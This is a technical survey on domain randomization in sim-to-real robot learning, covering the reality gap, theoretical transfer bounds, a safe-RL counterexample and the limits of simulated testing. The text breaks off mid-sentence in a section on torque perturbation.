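# Domain randomization and the factors nobody modeled: what robustness it gives and where it stops

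## What domain randomization does and what a designer can leave out

Domain randomization is a method of training robot controllers in simulation. The designer trains the controller in many copies of a simulator, a program that computes how a robot and its surroundings move. Each copy has its own weights, friction, delays or surface colors, picked at random from ranges the designer chose. Designers hope that a controller that copes with all the copies will also cope with the real world, which matches none of them exactly. The method is common in research on legged robots and in computer vision. Its value depends largely on whether training on the chosen variations also protects a robot against ones nobody anticipated.

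### How a robot learns in a simulator

The learned controller, called a policy, is a function that maps what the robot senses (joint angles, joint speeds, the tilt of the body) to its next action, such as a target angle for each motor. In current work it is nearly always a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the network learns from scores rather than from correct answers. The network acts, a physics engine computes where the body ends up a fraction of a second later, and the designer's reward function scores the result. For walking, Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, recommends weighing how well the robot follows the commanded speed against energy use, slipping and unsafe body motion. The learning algorithm then shifts the network's weights toward actions that scored higher, and the cycle repeats over many short runs, or episodes.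 *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports training a four-legged Unitree Go1 this way, with 4,096 simulated environments running at once on one graphics card.

The reality gap is the difference between how a simulator behaves and how the real system behaves. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, trace it to physical phenomena that the simulator omits, inaccurate parameter estimates, and the numerical method that divides continuous motion into small steps. For instance, simulators often underestimate friction, so a policy trained in one may send commands too weak to get the real robot moving.

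Learning makes the problem worse, because the algorithm keeps whatever earns reward, including movements that only the simulator's errors permit. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives examples of these errors, including bodies that sink into one another, false impulses from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick where they should slide. A gait that depends on such an error won't work on a real floor.

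*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the absolute difference between a policy's score in simulation and its score on the real machine. Domain randomization aims to make the policy's score depend little on the simulator's inaccuracies, without reducing those inaccuracies, so the performance gap can be small while the reality gap stays large.

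### The training objective

Written out, the method looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi;\xi)\big], \qquad J(\pi;\xi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\xi$ is one complete set of simulator parameters, such as a friction coefficient, a body mass and a delay, and $p$ is the probability distribution from which the training program draws $\xi$. The return $J(\pi;\xi)$ is the policy's expected total reward in the simulator with parameters $\xi$. It adds up the reward $r$ for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ over the $T$ steps of an episode. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 or slightly less, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over simulators drawn from $p$. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which $p$ puts all its probability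 on a single $\xi$.

A policy can have a high average return and still fail badly in rare conditions. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and very slippery floors come up in 2 percent of the draws. A policy that falls on all of those floors loses at most 0.02 in average return, and it may make up for that by walking faster on the other floors. Parameter values with zero probability under $p$ do not enter the average, so training neither rewards nor penalizes what the policy would do there.

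*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) gives the usual argument for transfer to reality, which is that a policy trained on a distribution of dynamics broad enough to include the real world's should work on the robot without further training (zero-shot transfer). The argument is good when the distribution does include the real dynamics, but most of the difficulty is in making sure that it does.

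Designers vary a fairly standard set of factors. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) varies ground friction to account for different floor materials; restitution (bounciness) for different colliding surfaces; mass, center of mass and inertia for robots whose weight is distributed differently from the design; and motor strength and delay for imperfect torque and slow signals. Lee adds sensor noise and external disturbances, often random pushes to the body. For policies that use cameras, designers also vary textures, lighting and the camera's position. The program draws each value from an interval called a training range. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, the range for foot friction was 0.4 to 1.1, and body mass varied by 5 to 20 percent around its starting value.

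The timing of the draws matters too. Designers commonly draw masses and friction once per episode and sensor noise at every step. Muratore and colleagues remark that drawing once per episode has no rigorous theoretical justification. A policy trained this way practices on many simulated robots, but each one stays the same throughout an episode, whereas a real robot heats up and its battery runs down as it works.

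Very wide ranges usually produce a conservative policy, one that gives up speed or precision to be safe across the whole range. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes this dilemma between narrow and wide ranges for a legged robot under a 15 kg load.

### Where the idea came from

Domain randomization is older than deep learning. In the history by Muratore and colleagues, Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that controllers could overfit to effects found only in simulation. In 1995, Nick Jakobi and colleagues achieved what was arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot by adding random noise to simulated sensors and actuators. Two years later, Jakobi proposed the "radical envelope of noise" hypothesis. He wrote that if an evolutionary algorithm produced controllers that were reliably fit in simulation, "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" the simulations are.

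*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) summarizes his recipe as completely randomizing every aspect of the simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomizing every aspect that does. A controller cannot come to depend on something that changes each time. Unlike coverage, this works by making the controller ignore the simulator's quirks, and it does not require any one draw to resemble the real world.

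In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate an object on a table from camera images. The training images were crude renderings in which every surface got a random color, gradient or checker pattern, with random lights and camera positions and up to ten irrelevant objects. They hypothesized that, with enough variability, the real world might look to the network like "just another variation". On real photographs, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, and a Fetch robot using its estimates picked up the target in 38 of 40 trials.

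Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, extended the method from appearance to physics. They trained policies to push a puck to a target with a robot arm while varying 95 parameters, including the mass of every link, the damping of every joint, the puck's friction and the time between actions. Each policy trained on about 100 million simulated steps of 0.04 seconds, or some 46 days of continuous motion, which a computing cluster simulated in about eight hours. A policy trained without randomization could not do the task on the real arm. The policies that transferred best had a memory of recent states and actions, from which they could infer the dynamics of the arm they were controlling.

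The approach spread quickly, and OpenAI used it for the robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube in 2019. The Shanghai team now describes zero-shot transfer as routine in legged locomotion, with contact-heavy manipulation lagging behind. Other researchers measure the robot instead of randomizing its dynamics. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) describes four-legged robots that walked zero-shot with no randomization of the dynamics. The researchers moved each robot's legs in the air for about 20 seconds, then fitted four numbers per joint and one overall delay to the recordings, which makes 49 numbers for a robot with twelve joints. For walking without cameras, a few well-chosen measurements can therefore replace randomization of the dynamics.

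### Four ways in which reality can escape the training

A hypothetical four-legged robot the size of a dog patrols a warehouse. Its designer varied foot friction between 0.4 and 1.1 and body mass by up to 20 percent, and trained it on flat and rough ground with random shoves. Real conditions can differ from these training conditions in four ways.

*A value falls outside its range.* If a designer varies friction in simulation but never below 0.4, the policy has no training on a steel loading ramp where rain has lowered friction to 0.2. The simulator could have produced that value, but because the range excluded it, the policy has to extrapolate on the ramp instead of interpolating between conditions it trained on.

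A designer may hold a parameter fixed even though the simulator could vary it. For example, the designer might use a single value for the delay between a command and the motor's response, but on the real robot the onboard computer is sometimes busy and commands arrive late. Designers fix parameters because the computation needed to average over simulators grows steeply with each one that varies. However, fixing a parameter can hurt performance on the real robot. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* tested this by freezing one factor at a time and retraining. Real-world success dropped most noticeably when the time between actions was frozen or the sensor noise was removed.

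Both cases are parametric mismatch, in which the simulator has the right equations but the wrong parameter values. Some setting of $\xi$ describes the real robot on its wet ramp, but training never sampled it. The designer can fix this by widening the range, letting the frozen parameter vary, or measuring the true value.

Some effects are missing from a simulator's equations, so no choice of parameter values can reproduce them. This is structural mismatch, and the warehouse robot's battery is an example. Motor torque scales with voltage, as Aljalbout and colleagues explain, so a hard push with the legs lowers the voltage and weakens the robot just when it needs the torque. Simulators rarely include batteries, because their behavior depends on load, temperature, age and history. Simulators also rarely model legs that bend under load or motors that weaken as they warm. The Shanghai team gives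 examples from robot arms, where the model omits a twisting cable or a soft gripper pad.

The coverage argument fails here as stated, because $p$ cannot produce the real robot, however wide the ranges. Randomization can still help, because a policy that has practiced with motors 20 percent too weak has practiced with something like a sagging battery, and a random shove resembles many forces that nobody modeled. The imitation is imperfect, since a weak simulated motor is usually weak for the whole episode, whereas a battery sags under load and partly recovers. How well varying a parameter substitutes for a missing effect has to be tested. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026), the result differed between two tasks on the same kind of leg, whose links form closed loops. When the robot pitched its body in place, broad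 random variation of the link parameters narrowed the gap between simulated and real ground forces, though by less than correcting the simulated dynamics did. When it walked in circles, the same variation left a larger velocity gap than no variation at all. The finding is limited to the ranges the researchers tried.

*Some events appear in no training scenario.* A guard dog seizes the robot's hind leg, or a worker picks the robot up by its handle and sets it down on a moving conveyor belt. The physics engine could compute either event with its existing equations, and friction and mass may be within their ranges, but no training episode included a dog or a conveyor. *Physical AI* calls this a distribution gap, which arises when training does not cover the starting states, objects and tasks that the robot meets. It is distinct from both parametric and structural mismatch. People are a common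 source of such events, since simulators usually reduce them to simple agents with preset movements.

How to classify an unexpected condition depends on the simulator as well as the world. Soft ground is a structural mismatch if the physics engine can simulate only hard floors, but it is a frozen parameter if the engine has a ground-stiffness setting that the designer left at its default.

### Known omissions, unknown unknowns and the question

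An unmodeled factor is anything that affects the real system but that the designer either did not include or did not vary in the training simulator. The designer may have left it out on purpose. Tobin and colleagues listed several effects that the simulators of 2017 did not capture, including flexing parts, play in the gears, wear and the motion of fluids. An engineer who knows that the simulator does not model the battery can test the real robot on a low charge or keep some torque in reserve.

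An unknown unknown is a factor that designers left out of the model without knowing it, so they cannot plan a test for it. The Shanghai team gives an invented but realistic example. A fleet of robots opens drawers in office kitchens, and at one site the pulls keep stalling although approach and grasp look correct in the logs. The simulated drawer opens without trouble. Engineers find the soft-close damper and catch missing from the simulation only when they pull the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper. The damper is then a known factor that they can model and vary.

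Nearly every experiment on the subject is limited because a researcher who withholds an effect from training to test the policy against it must already have thought of that effect. Such tests therefore provide evidence about unanticipated effects only by analogy. Records of machines working in uncontrolled places provide more direct evidence, but they make it much harder to tell what caused what.

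Training with varied simulation settings might make a policy robust in general, or only robust to the factors that were varied. The optimistic view is that a policy that cannot rely on any particular friction or mass must react to what its body is actually doing, and that this habit should help it handle surprises of every kind. Jakobi's hypothesis is the extreme version of this view. Peng and colleagues reported some evidence for the optimistic view when they fixed a bag of chips under the puck, which they had never simulated, and the arm succeeded about as often as before. But the bag lowered the friction, which they had varied, and also changed the contact in ways they had not, so the test doesn't show which kind of robustness the policy had.

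A policy may learn to handle what the designer varied and little else. Lee teaches that randomization can help when the real system falls within or near the variations in training, but that it guarantees nothing for arbitrary conditions. Tobin and colleagues' detector gives mixed evidence on how far robustness extends beyond those variations. When they left irrelevant objects out of training, its error on real scenes containing such objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, even though training still included all the random textures, lights and cameras. But a detector trained with plain geometric shapes as clutter found a can of Spam among grocery items it had never seen, and the robot picked up the can in 9 of 10 trials.

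The disagreement is therefore about how far "near" extends. On the pessimistic view, training with shoves and weak motors prepares the warehouse robot for a sagging battery only to the extent that the sag affects it like a shove or a weak motor, and the dog pulling at its hind leg is a new problem. On the optimistic view, the robot has learned to stay upright whatever is pulling on it.

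## What the mathematics guarantees and what it assumes

Several mathematical results make the coverage argument precise by bounding how much performance a policy can lose on the real system, provided that system is one of the simulators the training program can draw. For a factor that none of the simulators contains, the results are mostly counterexamples and lists of the assumptions a guarantee would need.

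### Simulators as a set of possible worlds

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, model the simulator as a set $\mathcal{U}$ of Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. The members of $\mathcal{U}$ differ only in that rule. For example, a robot has the same joints on a wet floor as on a dry one, but it slides further. Chen and colleagues assume that one member, $\mathcal{M}^*$, is the real system. The designer knows the set but not which member is real.

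The program draws one member per training episode, each with equal probability, and does not reveal the choice to the policy. Chen and colleagues suppose that training works perfectly and returns $\pi_{DR}$, the policy with the highest average return over the set. They then compare it with the best policy for the real system:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{DR}) = V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*} - V^{\pi_{DR}}_{\mathcal{M}^*}.$$

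Here $V$ is the expected total reward over the $H$ steps of an episode, and $V^{*}$ is the value that the best policy for $\mathcal{M}^*$ would reach. Each step earns at most 1, so no policy can lose more than $H$, and a bound is useful only if it is smaller than $H$. For a set of $M$ simulators, they prove that

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{DR}) = O\Big(D\sqrt{M^{3}H\log(MH)}\Big),$$

where $O$ hides a constant factor. The diameter $D$ limits how many steps the robot needs, on average and by the best route, to get from any state to any other. The loss grows with the square root of $H$, so the loss per step shrinks toward zero as the task gets longer. If the simulators are clearly different from one another, the loss grows only with powers of the logarithm of $H$. Chen and colleagues also prove that in the worst case every policy loses at least on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$, so the square root is unavoidable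 when the simulators can be very similar.

The proof compares $\pi_{DR}$ with a policy, constructed for the proof, that learns from experience to behave well in whichever simulator it is in. Let $C$ be the most that this policy can lose in any of the $M$ simulators in the set. Because $\pi_{DR}$ has the best average over the set, its average loss is at most $C$. Losses are never negative, so its loss in any single simulator is at most $M \times C$. This bound applies to the real system because it is one of the $M$ simulators.

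The comparison only works if the policy has memory. A policy that reacts only to the current joint angles must act the same on the wet and dry floors whenever the angles match, while one that remembers its last few steps can detect that a foot slid too far and change its gait. According to Chen and colleagues, a policy without memory can lose an amount proportional to $H$ in the worst case, however well it is trained. This fits the experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which the policies that did best on the real arm had memory.

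The bound is too loose to certify an actual robot. With 100 simulators and a diameter of 10 steps, and ignoring the constant and the logarithm, it falls below $H$ only when $H$ exceeds $D^2M^3$, or 100 million steps. A robot that makes 50 decisions per second would need about 23 days to take that many steps. The theorem does explain why the method can work without data from the real robot.

Training ranges are usually continuous intervals, which makes the set of simulators infinite. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the factor $M$ with $1/\nu$, where $\nu$ is the probability that a random draw lands close to the real system. They also require the policy's return to change smoothly near that system. If there are ten parameters and a draw counts as close only when each one lands within a particular tenth of its range, $\nu$ is one in ten billion. Doubling the width of all ten ranges makes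 $\nu$ about a thousand times smaller. In this worst-case analysis, wider ranges weaken the guarantee even when they include the real values, because more of the training goes to simulators that do not resemble the real robot.

Two other assumptions restrict the result. The diameter must be finite, meaning the robot can get from any state to any other. That is reasonable for an arm that can return to its starting position, but not for a walking robot that can break a leg on the stairs. Chen and colleagues construct a case without this assumption in which the loss is proportional to $H$. The draw must also stay fixed for the whole episode, so the theorem does not cover a battery that runs down during a patrol unless the state includes its charge.

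The most important assumption is that $\mathcal{M}^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{U}$, because the last step of the proof bounds the loss only for systems in $\mathcal{U}$. The wet loading ramp is outside $\mathcal{U}$, and so is any system with a structural mismatch.

### Linear systems and ranges fitted to data

According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds on the loss from domain randomization need at least a finite number of actions, which rules out a motor that can apply any torque in a range. There is an exception for simple systems. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study systems of the form

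$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

in which the next state is a fixed matrix times the current state, plus another fixed matrix times the control signal, plus random noise. The cost adds up the squared state and the squared control effort. Engineers have used this problem as a test bed for decades because they can solve it exactly when they know $A$ and $B$.

Here the designer doesn't know $A$ and $B$, and estimates them from $N$ experiments on the real system. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact. Robust control minimizes the worst-case loss over a region around the estimate that very probably contains the true values. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over draws from such a region.

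Fujinami and colleagues prove that the extra cost of domain randomization, compared with a controller designed from the true values, shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H F^{-1}\big).$$

In this formula, $F$ measures how much one experiment reveals about the unknown coefficients, and $H$ (now a matrix) measures how steeply the cost rises when the coefficients are wrong. With a large amount of data, no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor, and certainty equivalence matches it. The best known bound for robust control also shrinks as $1/N$, but with a larger multiplier.

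Allowing for uncertainty helps when data are scarce. In one of their examples, the state grows by 5 percent per step without control, but the estimate from the data is 1 percent. The controller designed for 1 percent is too weak, and the state keeps growing by about 0.8 percent per step. A robust controller designed for a region that includes the true value stabilizes the system. In simulations of a system with three state variables, repeated 500 times, domain randomization and robust control both needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to stabilize it, and domain randomization later overtook robust control.

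They could prove the early advantage for robust control but not for domain randomization. Because domain randomization averages performance over the region, they could not rule out a controller that does well over most of it and very badly near the true system. The proof also covers only narrow ranges. One condition limits the region's diameter to at most $\frac{1}{256}\|P\|^{-5}$, where $P$ is a matrix that describes the optimal cost. Since $\|P\|$ is at least 1 in their setup, the region can be at most about 0.004 across, in the units of the coefficients. Their bound also has a term that grows with the variance of the draws, so they recommend shrinking the region as data accumulate.

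Like Chen and colleagues, they assume that the equations are right and that the true coefficients lie within the region. They say robustness to wrong equations is a key reason the method succeeds in robotics, but leave the theory to future work.

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study how to choose the randomization ranges from recordings of the real system. Their method finds the normal distribution over simulator parameters that makes the recorded motions most probable, then trains the policy on draws from it. They prove that as the data grows, the distribution converges to the true parameters and its spread goes to zero. In the limit, the method estimates the robot's parameters without randomizing them, so any protection that the spread gave against unmodeled factors disappears.

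The theorem assumes that the real system is in the simulator family and that the recordings are enough to tell the parameters apart. If a robot's feet never slip, it moves the same way with a friction coefficient of 0.6 as with 0.9, so recordings of it can't be used to distinguish the two values. Fickinger and colleagues show that in such cases the method ends up with one of the distributions that fit the recordings equally well.

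The analysis also includes the case where no simulator in the family matches reality. The method still converges, but to whichever distribution best fits the recordings. For the warehouse robot, that distribution might represent the sagging battery as a constantly weak motor. The theorem does not cover how well the resulting policy would perform.

*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) reports simulated experiments that favor measuring a robot's parameters first, but it warns that the fitted equations were the same ones that generated the simulated "reality," so measurement was almost certain to succeed. In practice, structural mismatch is the main source of error, and fitting masses and lengths cannot remove it. Randomizing around an estimate can also fail if the estimate is wrong. In one of the paper's settings, the program drew a mass between 0.5 and 1.5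 when the true value was 2.0, so training never included the real system.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) names the studies by Chen, Fujinami, Fickinger and their colleagues as theoretical foundations of domain randomization. All three assume that the real system is one the simulator can produce.

### Why simulation alone cannot cover everything

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Arjovsky's thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), calls generalization to data unlike the training data "a problem unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand." The same limit applies to a robot trained in simulation.

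1. In zero-shot transfer, the training program turns simulators and random numbers into a policy. The real world plays no further part once the designer has built the simulator and chosen the ranges. Two different real worlds that led to the same simulator and ranges would therefore get the same policy.

2. Imagine two warehouses that are identical in every situation the simulator can produce. In both, a loop of packing strap catches the robot's hind leg, which never happened in training. In warehouse A, the strap tears if the robot pulls hard, and the robot stays trapped if it stands still. In warehouse B, someone has tied the strap to a loaded rack. The rack falls if the robot pulls, and a worker frees the robot if it stands still.

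3. Until the robot acts, its sensors give the same readings in both warehouses, so a memory of past readings does not help. The policy pulls with the same probability $q$ in both. It succeeds with probability $q$ in warehouse A and $1-q$ in warehouse B. These add up to 1, so in at least one warehouse it fails half the time or more.

4. More episodes, wider ranges or a larger network may change $q$, but no value of $q$ is good in both warehouses.

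The designer could add straps to the simulator, but the same argument would then apply to whatever else is missing from it. Automatic domain randomization has the same limit. It adjusts the ranges during training, but *Physical AI* points out that it does so only for parameters that someone chose to randomize.

The argument concerns guarantees over all conceivable worlds, so it does not show that a policy will fail in the world where the robot will work. The usual reply is that Warehouses A and B are not equally common, and that real worlds share much of their structure. Gravity pulls downward in all of them, pushing a foot backward against the floor moves the body forward, and a robot that tips to the left can usually save itself by stepping left. A policy that has learned these regularities can use them to respond to a disturbance it has never encountered.

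The reply has assumptions too. The unmodeled factor has to affect the robot through something that training varied, such as a force on the body, and by an amount that the policy can handle. The sensors have to show the effect in time. Most importantly, the response that worked in training has to be right for the new factor. A gust of wind probably meets all of these conditions for a robot that trained with random shoves. The strap in warehouse B doesn't meet the last one, because pulling free is sensible when most things hold a leg but disastrous with this strap. Some researchers train with forces that the simulator's own equations cannot produce, which makes the first condition easier to meet but doesn't change the others.

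The general difficulty, as Arjovsky describes it, is that an assumption has to be both approximately true in real problems and strong enough to improve generalization. The assumption that physics is the same everywhere is true, but the robot can't use it to decide whether to pull. It could decide if it assumed that every disturbance is like a shove, but that is sometimes false.

### When every simulator is close and the policy is still unsafe

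*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that assuming the simulator is only slightly wrong is not enough when the task has a safety limit. In its setting, the policy collects reward but must keep a separate running cost within a budget on average. That cost could be, for instance, one point for each moment a joint is too close to its mechanical stop.

The counterexample from As and colleagues has a starting state and two final states, "busy" and "idle". In the busy state, the robot receives 1 point of reward and incurs 1 point of cost at every step forever. In the idle state, both are zero. The robot chooses once between two actions, which lead to the busy state with slightly different probabilities. In reality, both probabilities are higher than in every simulator by the same small amount $\varepsilon$. The table gives the numbers for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.99,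 which makes the total discounted cost of the busy state 99 points. The budget that As and colleagues set equals 50.49 for these values.

| Action | Chance of busy state, simulated | Chance of busy state, real | Cost, simulated | Cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.51 | 0.52 | 50.49 | 51.48 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.51 | 49.50 | 50.49 |

Domain randomization selects the first action because it earns more reward and its simulated cost just fits the budget. On the real system, that action exceeds the budget, and only the second action is safe. The simulated copies are all alike in this example, so comparing them does not reveal the error they share.

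The violation is small, about 2 percent of the budget, and it shrinks with $\varepsilon$. The example shows that a policy that uses its whole safety budget in simulation has no margin left for the simulator's errors, not that a tiny modeling error leads to disaster. Those errors add up over a long task. As and colleagues prove that the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term proportional to the average distance between simulated and real predictions, with a multiplier that grows as the discount factor approaches 1.

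Their remedy is to make the simulated cost pessimistic. In the example, the simulators understate the cost of each action by 0.99. Adding 0.99 to both simulated costs puts the first action over the budget and leaves the second exactly on it. In practice, nobody knows the size of the error without data from the real system, so SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization) estimates it. At every step, the program asks several randomized simulators for the next state and measures how widely their answers spread. The training cost becomes

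$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a),$$

where $c$ is the ordinary cost of action $a$ in state $s$, $v$ is the spread of the predictions, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the policy should be. The policy learns to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree, such as the moment when a leg is about to stumble.

As and colleagues prove that the real system stays within the budget if the penalty is at least as large as the true error. The spread is a valid substitute for the true error under further assumptions, including that the real dynamics are close to the average of the randomized simulators in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. This divergence becomes infinite if the real robot can reach a next state to which the simulators give zero probability. The assumption can therefore hold when a friction value is slightly wrong,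 but it fails when the real robot can encounter an event that no simulator can produce.

They also tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged Unitree Go1, with ten. Ordinary domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but broke it on both real machines, whereas SPiDR stayed within it on both. The walking policies trained with SPiDR did not follow commands noticeably worse. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two machines, and the method does not remove the need for real trials. To choose $\lambda$, As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value on the real robot and lowering it until the measured cost approaches the budget.

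Another of their experiments bears on whether wider ranges help with factors that nobody varied. They trained a simulated race car with a simple model of steering and tested it in a more realistic simulator with tire forces and detailed motor behavior. With ordinary domain randomization, the car still broke the safety limit after they widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

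### A controller small enough to solve by hand

Sometimes, though, variation in one parameter does protect against a different factor. A controller with a single adjustable number shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be an error that the controller should bring to zero, such as a robot's distance from the middle of an aisle:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + b\,u_t, \qquad u_t = -k\,x_t.$$

The controller sees the error and orders a correction $k$ times as large. The robot carries out $b$ times what the controller ordered. The nominal robot has $b = 1$, and training draws $b$ uniformly between $1-w$ and $1+w$. After one step, the remaining error is $(1-bk)$ times the old one. The value of $k$ that makes its average square smallest is

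$$k = \frac{1}{1+w^2/3}.$$

With a narrow range, $w = 0.2$, this gives $k \approx 0.987$. After one step, the nominal robot has 1.3 percent of its error left and the worst simulated robot, with $b = 0.8$, has 21 percent, so every simulated case settles quickly.

Now suppose that the real robot's motors respond one step late, which the simulator did not include. The error follows

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - b\,k\,x_{t-1},$$

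because each correction is based on an outdated measurement. The error dies out only if $b \times k$ is below 1. For a robot with $b = 1.2$, which is within the training range, the product is 1.18. The robot overshoots the middle of the aisle by more each time, and its swings grow by about 9 percent per step.

With a wide range, $w = 0.9$, the best value is $k \approx 0.787$. The product for the same delayed robot is now 0.94, so the error dies out, though by less than 3 percent per step. Training did not include delay, but the controller remains stable because a very uncertain $b$ requires gentler corrections, which also happen to suit a slow motor. However, the nominal robot without delay now keeps 21 percent of its error after each step instead of 1.3 percent.

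This protection has limits that would not show up in the training results. A delayed robot with $b = 1.5$ still diverges under the gentler controller, although 1.5 is well inside the wide training range. With the delay, about 35 percent of the robots in that range diverge. If the delay is two steps instead of one, the product must stay below about 0.62, and even the nominal robot diverges.

A designer who knew about the one-step delay could choose $k = 0.25$. The delayed robot with $b = 1.2$ would then lose about 45 percent of its error per step, much more than the accidental protection provides. But a robot without the delay would lose only 25 percent per step, so this choice is good only if the delay exists.

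Memory does not necessarily help here. Without delay, a controller with memory could work out $b$ from its first correction and cancel the remaining error with its second. With the delay, the first correction appears to have done nothing. If the controller concludes from this, once and for all, that it is in the weakest robot from the narrow range, $b = 0.8$, it will set $k$ to 1.25 and make the nominal delayed robot unstable. A controller that kept revising its estimate might recover. The policy in the theorem by Chen and colleagues can safely identify its environment because that environment is guaranteed to be on its list.

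Randomizing one parameter over a wide range can therefore add a margin against another factor, but only by accident and with some loss of performance. It helped in the toy controller because caution about either $b$ or delay calls for a smaller $k$. If the missing factor had been a sticky joint that moves only when pushed hard, the gentler corrections would have made things worse.

### What a clean record in simulation shows

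Designers also use simulation to test a finished policy. Suppose the warehouse robot completes 3,000 independent simulated patrols without a fall. If its probability of falling on each patrol were $p$, the probability of no falls would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is 5 percent when $p$ is about 0.1 percent. An engineer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the robot falls on no more than about one simulated patrol in a thousand. When no trial fails, a common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

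This limit applies to patrols drawn from the same distribution as the test. Suppose that 98 percent of real patrols are like the simulated ones and 2 percent involve something new, such as the strap. The simulated record contains no information about those, so the failure rate among them could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The overall rate could then be as high as

$$0.98 \times 0.1\% + 0.02 \times 100\% \approx 2.1\%,$$

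which is 21 times the limit from the simulator. Running 3 million clean simulated patrols instead would lower the first term to almost nothing, but the total could still be as high as 2 percent. And the 2 percent is itself a guess, because nobody can count the unfamiliar situations by looking at the simulator.

Real patrols do sample the unfamiliar situations, in proportion to how often they occur. After 150 real patrols without a fall, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of about 2 percent on the overall failure rate, slightly lower than any number of simulated patrols could give in this example. But this evidence takes a lot of real operation to collect, especially when failures must be extremely rare, as in driving, where the necessary distances become enormous. It also applies only to the places and seasons in which the robot worked.

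Testing many policies weakens the evidence further. If an engineer tests 20 unsafe policies separately, and each test has a 5 percent chance of passing an unsafe policy, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64 percent. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) points out that the risk of an unsafe deployment grows in this way under an earlier method for approving improved policies. It also notes that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and depends on an assumed range of uncertainty, so the guarantee does not certify a particular policy in the environment where it will be used. The paper's alternative, Dejavu, tests each candidate policy for each real environment before the policy acts there, using data collected without adding risk.

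## Simulation experiments that add missing physics

Most guarantees for domain randomization assume that the training simulator can reproduce the real system. Researchers can break that assumption on purpose by training a policy in one simulator and running it in a second that includes an effect the first lacks, such as springs in the joints or soft ground. The second simulator stands in for reality, and the researchers know exactly which effect was missing from training.

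A real floor differs from its simulated copy in many ways at once, so a robot's fall on it rarely has one clear cause. With two simulators, a researcher can change one thing and repeat the test on thousands of simulated robots. But the researcher can only add effects that the second simulator can compute. Physics engines also share many simplifications, and these experiments give no evidence about effects that both simulators leave out.

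### Training in one physics engine and testing in another

In *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2018) trained simulated robots in the DART physics engine and tested them in MuJoCo, which computes contact forces differently. In some tests they added a delay, and in others they replaced a crude motor model with an accurate one or gave a one-legged hopping robot a soft foot instead of a rigid one.

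They compared ordinary randomized policies, with and without a memory of the last ten observations, with a method they called strategy optimization. This method gives the network the simulator's parameter values as an extra input during training, so it learns a different gait for each combination, such as a cautious one for low friction. A search program then runs the robot in the second simulator with various values of that input and keeps the values that earn the most reward. These values don't have to describe the second simulator correctly, as long as they produce a gait that works there.

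The randomized policies did not transfer well when the hopper moved from DART to MuJoCo, even after further training in MuJoCo with as much data as the search used. The search succeeded when training had varied five or ten parameters, but not when it had varied only two. Varying masses, friction and joint strength had therefore produced gaits that suited an unfamiliar contact model, but the robot needed trials in the new simulator to find them. Each condition had only three training runs.

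The word "unmodeled" sometimes has a narrower meaning than it does in these tests. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained policies on the worst-performing fraction of simulated runs, so that a good average would not hide rare failures. They reported robustness to unmodeled effects, but defined these as parameters that stay fixed in training and differ in the test, so the result concerns parametric mismatch rather than missing physics.

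### Randomization as an extra torque

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, worked out what randomizing parameters does to a simulated robot's motion. A simulator computes that motion from an equation of the form

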